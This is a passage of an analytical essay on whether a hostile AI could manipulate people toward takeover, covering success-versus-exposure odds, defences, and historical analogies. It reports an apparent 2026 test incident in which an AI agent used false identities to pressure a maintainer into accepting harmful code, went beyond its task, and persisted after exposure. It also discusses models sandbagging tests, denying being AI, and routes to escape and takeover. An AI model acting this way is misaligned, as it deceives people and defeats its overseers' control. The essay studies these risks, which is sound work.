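If an AI keeps trying until it succeeds or is exposed, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of exposure, it wins 17 per cent of the time. If the chance of exposure is only 0.1 per cent, it wins 91 per cent of the time. If the chance of exposure stays at 5 per cent but the chance of success is 10 per cent, it wins 69 per cent of the time.

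The ratio of s to d matters most, so becoming ten times harder to catch helps the AI about as much as becoming ten times more persuasive. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure something like s, and very few measure d, so we know much less about d.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that a single success is enough, and that exposure ends the effort. The table shows how the odds change if the AI needs five successes before anyone discovers it, or if people must expose it three times to stop it.

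| Success per attempt | Exposure per attempt | One success, one exposure | Five successes needed | Three exposures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 0.01% | 42% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 62% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 69% | 13% | 97% |

A plan with several steps is hopeless for a clumsy manipulator but quite feasible for a very discreet one. An opponent that can try again after being caught is also much more dangerous than one that gets a single chance.

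Attempts may not be independent. People who uncover one may look for others, which raises d, while an AI that learns from its failures can raise s. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that a misaligned AI could easily use manipulation of individuals as a reliable way to reach its goals, at least for now. The table supports this for present systems if their chance of exposure is a few per cent per attempt. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because nobody knows how far it could lower that chance.

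### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, an AI tried to manipulate real people during a test, and people stopped it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was testing seven models by having each solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

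In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 used several false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

A stranger helped the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the problem and posted a warning. One of the agent's identities argued with him, and a second then supported the first. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help him evaluate it, and found that he was right.

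The test conditions were unusual. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the most that the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had given them any instructions about deceiving people.

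It is also unclear whether the agent thought its surroundings were real. SC Media reports that in its written reasoning, the agent sometimes treated them as real and sometimes as part of the test. An agent that thinks nobody real is watching has less reason to hide carefully, so people may have caught this one more easily than they would catch an AI that knew its actions had real consequences.

Experts disagree about the motive behind the incident. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that the agents were asked to hack and did so, and that talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried. He points out that developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent such behaviour and still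 have not managed to.

Sceptics can say that ordinary human caution worked well in this case. A student and a maintainer who had no warning defeated one of the most capable models in the world, and the institute's security team stopped every run about an hour after noticing unusual data leaving its systems.

Proponents can reply that the behaviour began on 25 July and the security team noticed it only on 28 July, through general monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the agents. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Mythos 5 is also far from a superintelligence. And the known incidents are only the ones somebody noticed, which is why AISI is now searching its past tests for others.

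Both assumptions behind the race formula failed to some extent. Exposure did not make the agent give up. After Demir's warning, it changed what it had posted to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It stopped because the institute controlled the computers it was running on. The attempts were also not independent. Agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, which helped the attackers. The defenders benefited too, because Demir came across a second attempt aimed at the same developer while investigating the first. There were too few cases, most of them part of one sustained effort, to estimate s and d from the incident.

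### Can people tell when an AI is deceiving them?

People who know that a friendly stranger is an AI have a reason to be careful. In the AI Security Institute's deception games with 16,000 people, an AI therefore had to pass as a human to get secrets, or persuade people to talk anyway. Gausen calls AI "superhuman" at this but gives no scores for the AI or for human players, so it is unclear how large the AI's lead is.

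The institute's *RealityTest* (2026) examines what people do when they are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. In a survey of 503 British adults, 63 per cent said this had happened to them, mostly in customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries a series of imaginary conversations, in writing or speech, and asked what they would say next to find out. People asked directly in only 31 per cent of the 3,152 replies, and in 37 per cent they did not explicitly probe the other party's identity.

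In scenarios that involved deception, such as scams and fake romances, where knowing the answer would have protected them most, people asked least often whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers suggest that people on dating sites avoid asking directly because the question might offend a real match.

Asking would not have helped much anyway. When researchers directly asked 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent, the models disclosed that they were AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then told the models with the highest disclosure rates never to say that they were AI, and their rates fell to between 3 and 27 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 went from almost 90 per cent to below 5.

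*RealityTest* measures whether models admit what they are, not whether people believe them when they deny it, and it doesn't compare them with human liars. The result is barely relevant to a hostile AI, which would give whatever answer suited it. Some participants proposed a practical test instead, such as a video call. This is better than asking, but criminals can fake video calls too, as they did at Arup.

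The small study *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) had people chat with a human and an AI that both followed the same instructions, based on the methods of romance fraudsters. The AI earned more trust, and participants sent it most of their messages. Some briefly wondered whether it was human, but nearly all of them decided that it was. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, compared with the 11 expected from guessing.

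The AI had therefore left clues, but people made little use of them until somebody told them to look. This suggests that d may be very low for a person who suspects nothing and much higher after a warning. The task was also unusually easy by then, because participants knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI. It would be much harder for a minister who hears that one of the several hundred people she deals with might be working for an AI.

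Games in which everyone expects lies show similar results. In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia, and the others try to identify them from what people say. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares 35 games played by AI agents with games played by humans, and finds that the AI mafia were consistently harder to identify from the transcripts. However, those agents were lying to other AIs. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that most research of this kind measures how well models deceive and detect one another, and instead uses a game in which a human questions two models.

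None of these studies gives a value for d in a long campaign against officials who have colleagues, records and time to check. But they suggest people should not count on spotting a lie from the conversation alone. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were also bad at telling accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones.

### Which defences survive a much abler opponent?

If individuals rarely see through a good deception, and training them helps only a little, groups need protections that work even when nobody sees through it. Demir, for example, was beginning to lose his argument with the agent. Running the code helped because the result did not depend on who argued better.

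Many other facts can settle an argument in this way. An auditor can count the stock in a warehouse, and a chemist can repeat a measurement, without judging whether the person who made the claim is honest. Such checks should hold up fairly well against an opponent much cleverer than the checker. But a superintelligence might write code that behaves well in the test and badly afterwards, or influence the choice of test, as the adviser did in the chemical plant example. So someone the AI has not been advising has to choose what to check.

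Several checkers are better than one only if they judge independently. If five people each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong, and their chances are independent, at least one will notice 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five ask the same AI whether everything looks all right, the figure may be no better than 30 per cent. If that AI is the one behind the plot, it may be close to zero.

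Identity verification works well against strangers using false identities. AISI mentions reports that state-linked groups have used AI to create such identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. Meeting recruits in person would make this much harder. Digital signatures offer stronger protection because persuasion can't make a forged signature valid. The AI would have to steal the key, break the cryptography or persuade the owner to sign. But it could also recruit a real employee, and identity checks wouldn't reveal that he was working for it.

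In the race formula, delay alone does not change the AI's chance of winning, even if every attempt takes ten times as long. A waiting period does help if it lowers s, as it would if nobody could let the Friday visitor into the records room before Monday. It also helps if more people look at the request in the meantime, which raises d, or if people use the time to improve their defences or replace the AI.

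Procedures can also limit how much an AI can say. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, suggests restricting the length and speed of an AI's messages. Present models lost their lead over the debaters under these restrictions. A committee could require every proposal to fit on one page, though a superintelligence might also be better at choosing what to include.

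Slow procedures have drawbacks that a hostile AI could exploit. A company that takes a month to make decisions its rivals make in a day will question the delay. Most rules also allow exceptions in an emergency, so the AI could wait for an emergency or help cause one.

Warnings from earlier victims could make a large campaign very risky for the AI. If it needs a hundred human helpers and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent. Warnings can also undo some of the damage, as later corrections did in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories.

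But a victim who notices nothing can't warn anyone, and one who does notice may be too ashamed to speak. Most warnings also describe a method, such as a fake call from the bank, and a more capable opponent can change its methods faster than news of them spreads. Against such an opponent, warnings should be more effective if they lead someone to investigate and shut the AI down than if they only tell the next victim what to look out for. In July they did this only partly, because the institute's own monitoring led to the shutdown, not Demir's warning.

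### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use AI too, as Demir did when he asked Claude about code that another of Anthropic's models had written. Some evidence suggests that AI is good at uncovering plots when the two sides are evenly matched. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game like Mafia in which the members of a secret evil team know one another and the good players do not know whom to trust. Patel describes models carrying out elaborate joint deceptions, and opposing models pooling what they know to break up the conspiracies. He also finds that current models are limited in long-term strategy, which is a weakness for either side.

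A superintelligence would be more capable than the AI assistants people had. If the gap were large, those assistants might miss the same things humans would. They would still be useful for dull work that humans skip, such as comparing what an AI has told each of thirty officials, because spotting a contradiction between two messages doesn't take a superintelligence.

Another idea is to point out manipulation as it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that marks manipulative tactics during a conversation. Participants talk to an AI for seven to ten turns, rate their belief again and then learn what hidden incentive the AI had. The design is suited to catching an AI that flatters or applies pressure in recognisable ways. However, the advisers in Sabour and colleagues' study did not need a list of tactics to steer people. If an AI recommends the wrong product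 in a friendly and reasonable tone, the interface may have little to mark.

Developers can also build defences into the models. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. These defences protect well against a person who misuses an obedient model. But a hostile superintelligence would have no reason to follow the instruction, and it could do a lot of harm even with accurate information.

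The assistants might also need protecting. During the July incident, an agent tried to influence other AI systems that it expected to read its messages, and one agent offered to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. If the defenders' assistants were copies of the hostile AI, or shared its goals, relying on them would be worse than having none. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, although models trained on similar data may share weaknesses.

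The defences most likely to survive are those that do not weaken as the opponent gets cleverer: physical control of the computers, keys that no single person holds, and decisions that need the consent of people who get their information from different places. But these defences work only while people keep using them. Few people would suspect an adviser who recommended cutting red tape, so an attempt to argue against a safety rule has a very low chance of being detected (d), which favours the manipulator in the race to succeed before being caught.

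### What developers watch for

AI developers are in the best position to notice a dangerous ability early, but they have disagreed about whether to look for manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks the company tests its models for, originally included persuasion. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including investigating misuse and prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

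Both policies mainly address people who use an AI to manipulate others. They are less suited to a hostile AI, which might start by manipulating the developer's own staff. They are also largely voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and say only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

Listing manipulation as a risk category also does little unless the tests for it work. Gausen explains that the most common tests either check whether a model refuses to manipulate or have it talk to a simulated user. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they measure what the model says, not how it affects people. Experiments with human participants measure that effect directly but take far more time and money, so a developer is unlikely to run a large one on every new version.

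A hostile AI that understood why it was being tested could also do badly on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. A low score on a persuasion test is therefore rather poor evidence that a hostile superintelligence couldn't manipulate people, even though the same score would be good evidence about an honest model.

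Monitoring what an AI does during a test or after release is harder to evade in this way, because the AI has to act at some point to change anything. Since July, AISI has been introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen, and its researchers must now justify internet access each time. In the race, these measures raise d even if the target notices nothing. They would have been useful against Mythos 5, whose traffic looked odd enough to set off a general alarm. They would be less useful against an AI that manipulated people by giving slightly biased answers when they asked for advice, because its traffic would look normal.

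## Is influence over people enough to destroy humanity?

Suppose nobody catches the AI in time, and a general, a minister and the head of a large company now do more or less what it suggests. The AI still has to turn this influence into something that could destroy humanity. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes "power-over", the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not, from "power-to", the capacity to carry out a wide range of actions. Manipulation gives an AI power over people. Whether it also gives the AI the power to build weapons, win wars or keep itself running depends on whom it influences and what those people control.

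### Backing several people at once

In the modest version of the case, the AI could work through human proxies without having to persuade the public itself. It could help several ambitious people with their speeches, strategy and fundraising, and drop those who got nowhere. If one of them became a dictator, he could order people to build things that the AI could not build by itself, as Stalin did with nuclear weapons.

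Alternatively, the AI could win over a few people who already hold important posts. The leaders of AI companies would be obvious candidates because they use their own models, tend to expect AI to turn out well, and run products that reach hundreds of millions of people.

Proponents often cite Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler, who all rose to power partly through other people's backing. In 1799, the French politician Emmanuel Sieyès was planning a coup and wanted a general to lead it. His first choice died in battle, so he turned to Napoleon. In 1917, the German government let Lenin cross Germany on his way home from exile, hoping he would take Russia out of the war. In January 1933, a few politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor, although the Nazi Party had never won as much as 40 per cent of the vote.

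These cases support the claim that winning over a few people can be enough to put someone in power. They give weaker support to the idea that his backers can control him afterwards. Lenin did take Russia out of the war, but Napoleon soon pushed Sieyès aside, and the politicians who expected to control Hitler failed. An AI might make itself more useful to a ruler than Sieyès did, but a ruler with an army could still replace it with another adviser.

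### Luck and crises

Critics answer that these men were lucky. In January 1917, Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution, but the Tsar fell less than two months later. Hitler's party won under 3 per cent of the vote in 1928, before the Depression. We also tend to forget people who tried to take power and failed, just as we forget unsuccessful persuaders.

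Proponents reply that dictators have an unusually strong desire for power and plan how to get it, which would be a strange coincidence if luck explained everything. This is true, but luck could still matter a great deal. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has this kind of ambition, including all of the world's fifty dictators. Ambition would then have helped the dictators enormously, but about 800,000 people would have it, and only one in 16,000 of them would be a dictator.

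An AI would do better by choosing people who already led a party or an army. If it backed twenty people in different countries, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 18 per cent. If its help raised each person's chance to 5 per cent, the figure would be 64 per cent. So backing several people helps a good deal, but only if each has a reasonable chance to begin with.

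The AI could also wait for a crisis serious enough to bring down a country's system of government. If a typical country has one every fifty years, an AI watching fifty countries would see about one a year. It could also try to provoke one, and widespread use of AI may cause some anyway, for instance by putting large numbers of people out of work. However, such crises happen more often in weak states, and controlling a small, poor country would not give the AI any chip factories. A company might also replace the AI with a newer model while it waited. And people who start a crisis often lose control of it. For example, the liberals who took over from the Tsar in March 1917 had lost power by November.

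Even successful dictators depend on other people. Napoleon abdicated in 1814 after his marshals refused to march on Paris. AI could end this dependence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could acquire an AI workforce loyal only to them, and that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A ruler who replaced his officers with AI would no longer have to fear their refusal. But a hostile AI would want him to do this, because he would then depend on it instead.

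### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) looks at older precedents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and made allies of peoples who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault on the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 local ones. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he captured the Inca emperor.

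Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue that a conqueror doesn't need more power than everyone else combined. The Spaniards had better weapons and, he thinks, more experience of this kind of diplomacy, but neither advantage was overwhelming. In his version of an AI takeover, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

One reader objected that disease explains the conquests in the Americas much better than cunning does. Smallpox had killed the previous Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived, and within a few years it had killed most of the population. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.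 He said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

His best reply to the objection is the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Plague did not help him, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he failed to take Aden, so he could not close the Red Sea to his rivals' trade.

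Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures to set against these successes. This seems too generous. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. The historical record needs care too, because much of it comes from the conquerors. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that they presented the conquest as a just war and the local people as childlike.

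The conquests show that a small group can win by turning its opponents against one another. They are weaker evidence that an AI could do the same, because Cortés's men could fight and could live on local food, while an AI would need its human allies to supply chips and a power station.

### Would rivals cancel out each gain?

Some sceptics think power works much like an efficient market, where prices already reflect what traders know, so nobody can expect easy profits. In their view, ambitious people have already taken the easy opportunities to gain power, and when someone finds a new one, rivals copy it or unite against him.

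nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, gives some rough estimates that fit this view. They put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Routes that involve the leader of an AI company account for only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These numbers are partly guesses, and they concern obedient AI. They also suggest where the objection is weakest, because most of the risk involves a head of government. An AI that had won over a head of government would have won over one of the people best placed to stop it, though other governments could still react.

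Markets are also less efficient when some traders know more than others. Binder describes how Lyndon Johnson became powerful as Democratic leader in the US Senate, a post that other politicians thought hardly worth having. The previous two leaders had lost their seats. Johnson found out what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee places as possible trades. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but he got them places they preferred, and they knew he might not help them again if they crossed him. Other ambitious senators had overlooked this opportunity for years. An AI could keep track of far more people and possible deals than Johnson could. However, his power depended on his post, and he lost much of it when he became vice-president in 1961.

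Rivals may also see a newcomer's power growing and still not resist it. Binder points out that anyone who refuses a good deal from the newcomer loses all its benefits, but hardly slows the newcomer down if everyone else accepts. Many of the Aztecs' enemies joined Cortés. Competition between AIs might limit how much any one of them gains, but Binder thinks small advantages could also compound until one AI was far ahead.

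Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, expects that billions of capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that many of them, as well as people, might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side. Kraus replies that people might not need perfect control over the agents to prevent widespread collusion.

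I find the efficient-market objection fairly strong against an AI only somewhat better than the best human politicians, because its rivals could see what it was doing and copy much of it. The objection is weaker against an AI that gains power faster than people can react, or through help that looks harmless.

### What an AI would still need people for

Even an AI that controlled a government would need people to keep its computers running. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR describes a way to tell when this would no longer be true. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human died. It would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips, and build the robots that do all this. No current AI can do this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, suggests measuring progress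 towards self-sufficiency because it also shows how much bargaining power people are losing.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, disagree about when AI will no longer need humans. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He expects robots to be the main obstacle, because they lack anything as good as a human hand and need frequent repairs. He also points out that much industrial knowledge exists only in people's heads. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories working again.

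Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these jobs because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots' minds are probably a bigger problem than their bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would be making about 10 million a year a decade from now. Lee accepts that production can grow predictably once it takes off, but argues that a robot that breaks down every week does not replace many workers. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might design tiny machines that copy themselves instead of relying on such robots.

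How much manipulation an AI needs depends on how many people it needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems could not keep running without tens of millions of workers. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few willing or coerced helpers could make a takeover much easier. Lee doubts that the number could fall so far while robots still needed any human help, because the work is spread across so many places. Even if a mine in Chile needed a person for only 1 per cent of its tasks, that person would have to be in Chile.

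However, an AI would not have to manipulate each of these workers. Miners and electricians already do this work for wages, and most of them would carry on if an AI secretly controlled the government, as long as it paid them. The AI would have to win over or deceive the people who might otherwise organise the workers against it. It could also persuade people that AI was now safe, so that they would build more robots and hand more work over to them. This would be hard to guard against, because people would also build and use more robots if AI really were safe.

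### Takeover, loss of control and extinction

An AI that killed everybody too early would also destroy itself. Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they wiped out the last person. This gives an AI with long-term plans a strong reason to keep people alive for a while, but not an AI that wants only to destroy humanity and does not care what happens to it afterwards. The argument's first premise covers both kinds of AI.

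A takeover could come much earlier than extinction. Lee imagines a society where an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes people would not put up with it. Whether they would depends partly on persuasion.

Controlling a dictator would not be enough for a takeover, because people might still get their power back. Dictators die, and their successors may not want the AI as an adviser. The AI would have to keep its influence through every change of ruler, or stop depending on rulers before it lost that influence.

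People could also lose control permanently without any AI seizing it. Bales mentions that the spread of AI might make the world so complex that humans could no longer understand or shape it. AI systems could speed this up by manipulating people into handing over one decision after another. The result might be very bad, but people could remain alive and even prosperous.

### Winning by numbers or technology

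A hostile AI might not need to be especially persuasive. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering us. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and perhaps reach a population of billions.

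People could still switch off the computers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. Some allies might respond to threats or lies, and others to a genuine promise of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. This plan involves some manipulation, but criminals and spies already recruit people in these ways. It depends more on whether hundreds of millions of AIs would work together against humanity. If many of them sided with people, they would add their numbers to the defence.

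Other writers expect a hostile superintelligence to win through superior technology. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's chances with those of a cavalry regiment from 1825 against a modern army. In their story, an AI called Sable gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus objects that better security at AI companies and laboratories could block several of these steps. Nobody knows how quickly even a superintelligence could develop such weapons. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher quoted in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, adds that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into a government or an army that has evolved over decades.

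A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's views, argues that if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became clearly superintelligent, it would be much harder to say whether a takeover was likely. People could use the time to improve their defences, but the AI could use it to gather allies.

The overall conclusion that a hostile superintelligence would probably win depends less on manipulation because the AI could also use numbers or technology. If each of the three routes had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 66 per cent. In practice they are not independent, since close control of the AI's computers would hinder all three. They can also be combined, as when an AI persuades a laboratory to make something it has designed. Even if nobody could be talked into very much, people might still be in danger from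 the other routes. But if an AI won with a new weapon, that would not show that manipulation was enough.

### Does a powerful AI leave people powerless?

Bales points out that one party can gain power without another losing it. Someone who invents a cure for cancer may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. So even if AI systems acquire a great deal of power to do things, people do not necessarily lose theirs.

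He distinguishes three ways in which people might lose power. AI could dominate them, which means exercising illegitimate power over them. It could prevent them from building good lives, for instance by taking the resources they need. Or it could deprive humanity of influence over the direction of civilisation. For example, humans might keep most of the Earth and live well there while AI ran the rest of the galaxy.

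An AI seeking people's labour might also do better by paying them than by forcing them, because war is risky and people could fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. Bales thinks the most radical kinds of disempowerment become much more likely if an AI has goals so large that more resources would always help it achieve them. He considers the arguments for expecting such an AI speculative and the matter unsettled.

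Some of these doubts do not apply if the AI is hostile. Bales assumes only that AI systems do not care about human flourishing, but a hostile AI wants an outcome that harms people and would not be content to trade with them forever. It might still trade with them for a long time if it needed their work.

Bales says that an AI has most reason to seek power over people in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control them but still needs their labour or fears their resistance. Manipulation would also be most useful to it there, because a weaker AI could not influence enough people and a much stronger one might not need to. It is unclear how long an AI would stay in this zone, or whether the zone exists, since any AI able to control humanity might already be able to do without people.
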